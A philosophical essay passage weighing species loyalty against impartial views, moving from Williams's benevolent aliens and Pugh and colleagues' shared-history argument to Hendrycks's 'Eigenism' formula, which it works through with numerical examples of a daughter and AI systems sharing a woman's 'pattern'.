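Williams imagines benevolent aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species causes trouble, so they will painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate, and others would resist under a slogan like "Defend humanity". Williams then supposes that the aliens, who are fair-minded and know our history, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. People who regard loyalty to humans as a mere prejudice might have to agree. Williams says the only question left to ask is "Which side are you on?"

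Williams's aliens are much like the benevolent AI that Teslo describes. The main difference is that people make and teach AI systems. For Williams this would not be enough to put them on our side, because he defends loyalty to one's species. His view resembles the shared-descent rule in this respect, though he never claims that anything passes from parent to child.

Pugh and his colleagues object that a racist could say the same about race. Williams thinks racism is different because racists who had to defend themselves invented false claims about intelligence and character, while people who say "it's a human being" seem to need no such support. But a racist could drop the false claims and treat race as a basic reason, and he would be no better. Perhaps we have never had to defend our preference for humans only because no other creature could ask us to.

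They also doubt that our readiness to save people from a burning building shows loyalty to a species. If the people inside were permanently unconscious, we would be much less ready to mobilise every resource to save them. This suggests we care about humans because we usually assume they have minds like ours.

In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams by pointing out that he was describing how these attitudes work in actual life, and never said that the difference proves our loyalty to humans is not a prejudice. Grau is right about what Williams wrote, but this defence doesn't answer the racist's basic reason. His account of what "human" means is more helpful. Savulescu imagined discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon, and argued that since we would not much mind, species cannot matter to us. Grau answers that we would still count those neighbours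 as human, because the everyday idea of a human being doesn't depend on chemistry or genes. If so, loyalty to humans might one day extend to an AI system that had lived among people as one of them, though no current system has.

Pugh and his colleagues then offer a better basis for preferring humans. Following the philosopher Thomas Hurka, they say that people may favour those with whom they share a history that produced something good. A man has reason to favour his wife over an exact copy of her, because he has no history with the copy. Two former SS soldiers also share a history, but it was evil, so it justifies no special loyalty. Humans share the history in which our species developed its distinctive abilities and produced science, art and medicine.

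They conclude that we may save humanity rather than a more valuable alien civilisation, at least up to a point, and that we may refuse to replace ourselves with superior beings even if an impartial judge would consider this a clear improvement. This is a good answer to Shiller, and it comes partly from Savulescu, whose principle that parents should choose the child with the best prospects was one of Shiller's models. But the answer is limited. It allows people to keep having human children instead of making happier machines. If AI systems with minds like ours already existed, it would not allow people to destroy them to make room for more children. People and AI systems might also come to share a history as they worked together over the centuries.

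Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to make this kind of partiality exact. He counts each being's well-being in proportion to how much of one's own "pattern" that being carries. The pattern is roughly the traits, memories and relationships that make someone who they are. When several beings carry the same piece of it, they divide the credit for that piece equally. He rejects the utilitarian view on which a being would willingly give way to any other that was slightly happier.

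Suppose half of a woman's pattern is common culture and half is family memories and traits. After her death, a daughter would carry both halves, and nine AI systems would carry only the culture. The daughter gets all the credit for the family half and a tenth of the credit for the culture, or 0.55, and the AI systems share the other 0.45. If her well-being is 1 and theirs is 3 each, the total weighted by credit is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 3, or 1.9. Without a daughter, the family half disappears and the total is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, so the woman has reason to want a daughter. But if not having a daughter freed enough resources to raise each AI system's well-being to 4, the total would be 0.5 × 4, or 2, and the woman would have reason to prefer leaving only the AI systems.

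The result is stranger if the AI systems also carry the family half, because a daughter then lowers the total. With her, ten beings share the whole pattern and the total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 2.8. Without her it is 3, even if she would have used nothing that the AI systems needed. Under this formula, a family that kept good enough records for AI systems to carry its half could lower the total by having children. Hendrycks presents the formula as a starting point and says there may be better ones.
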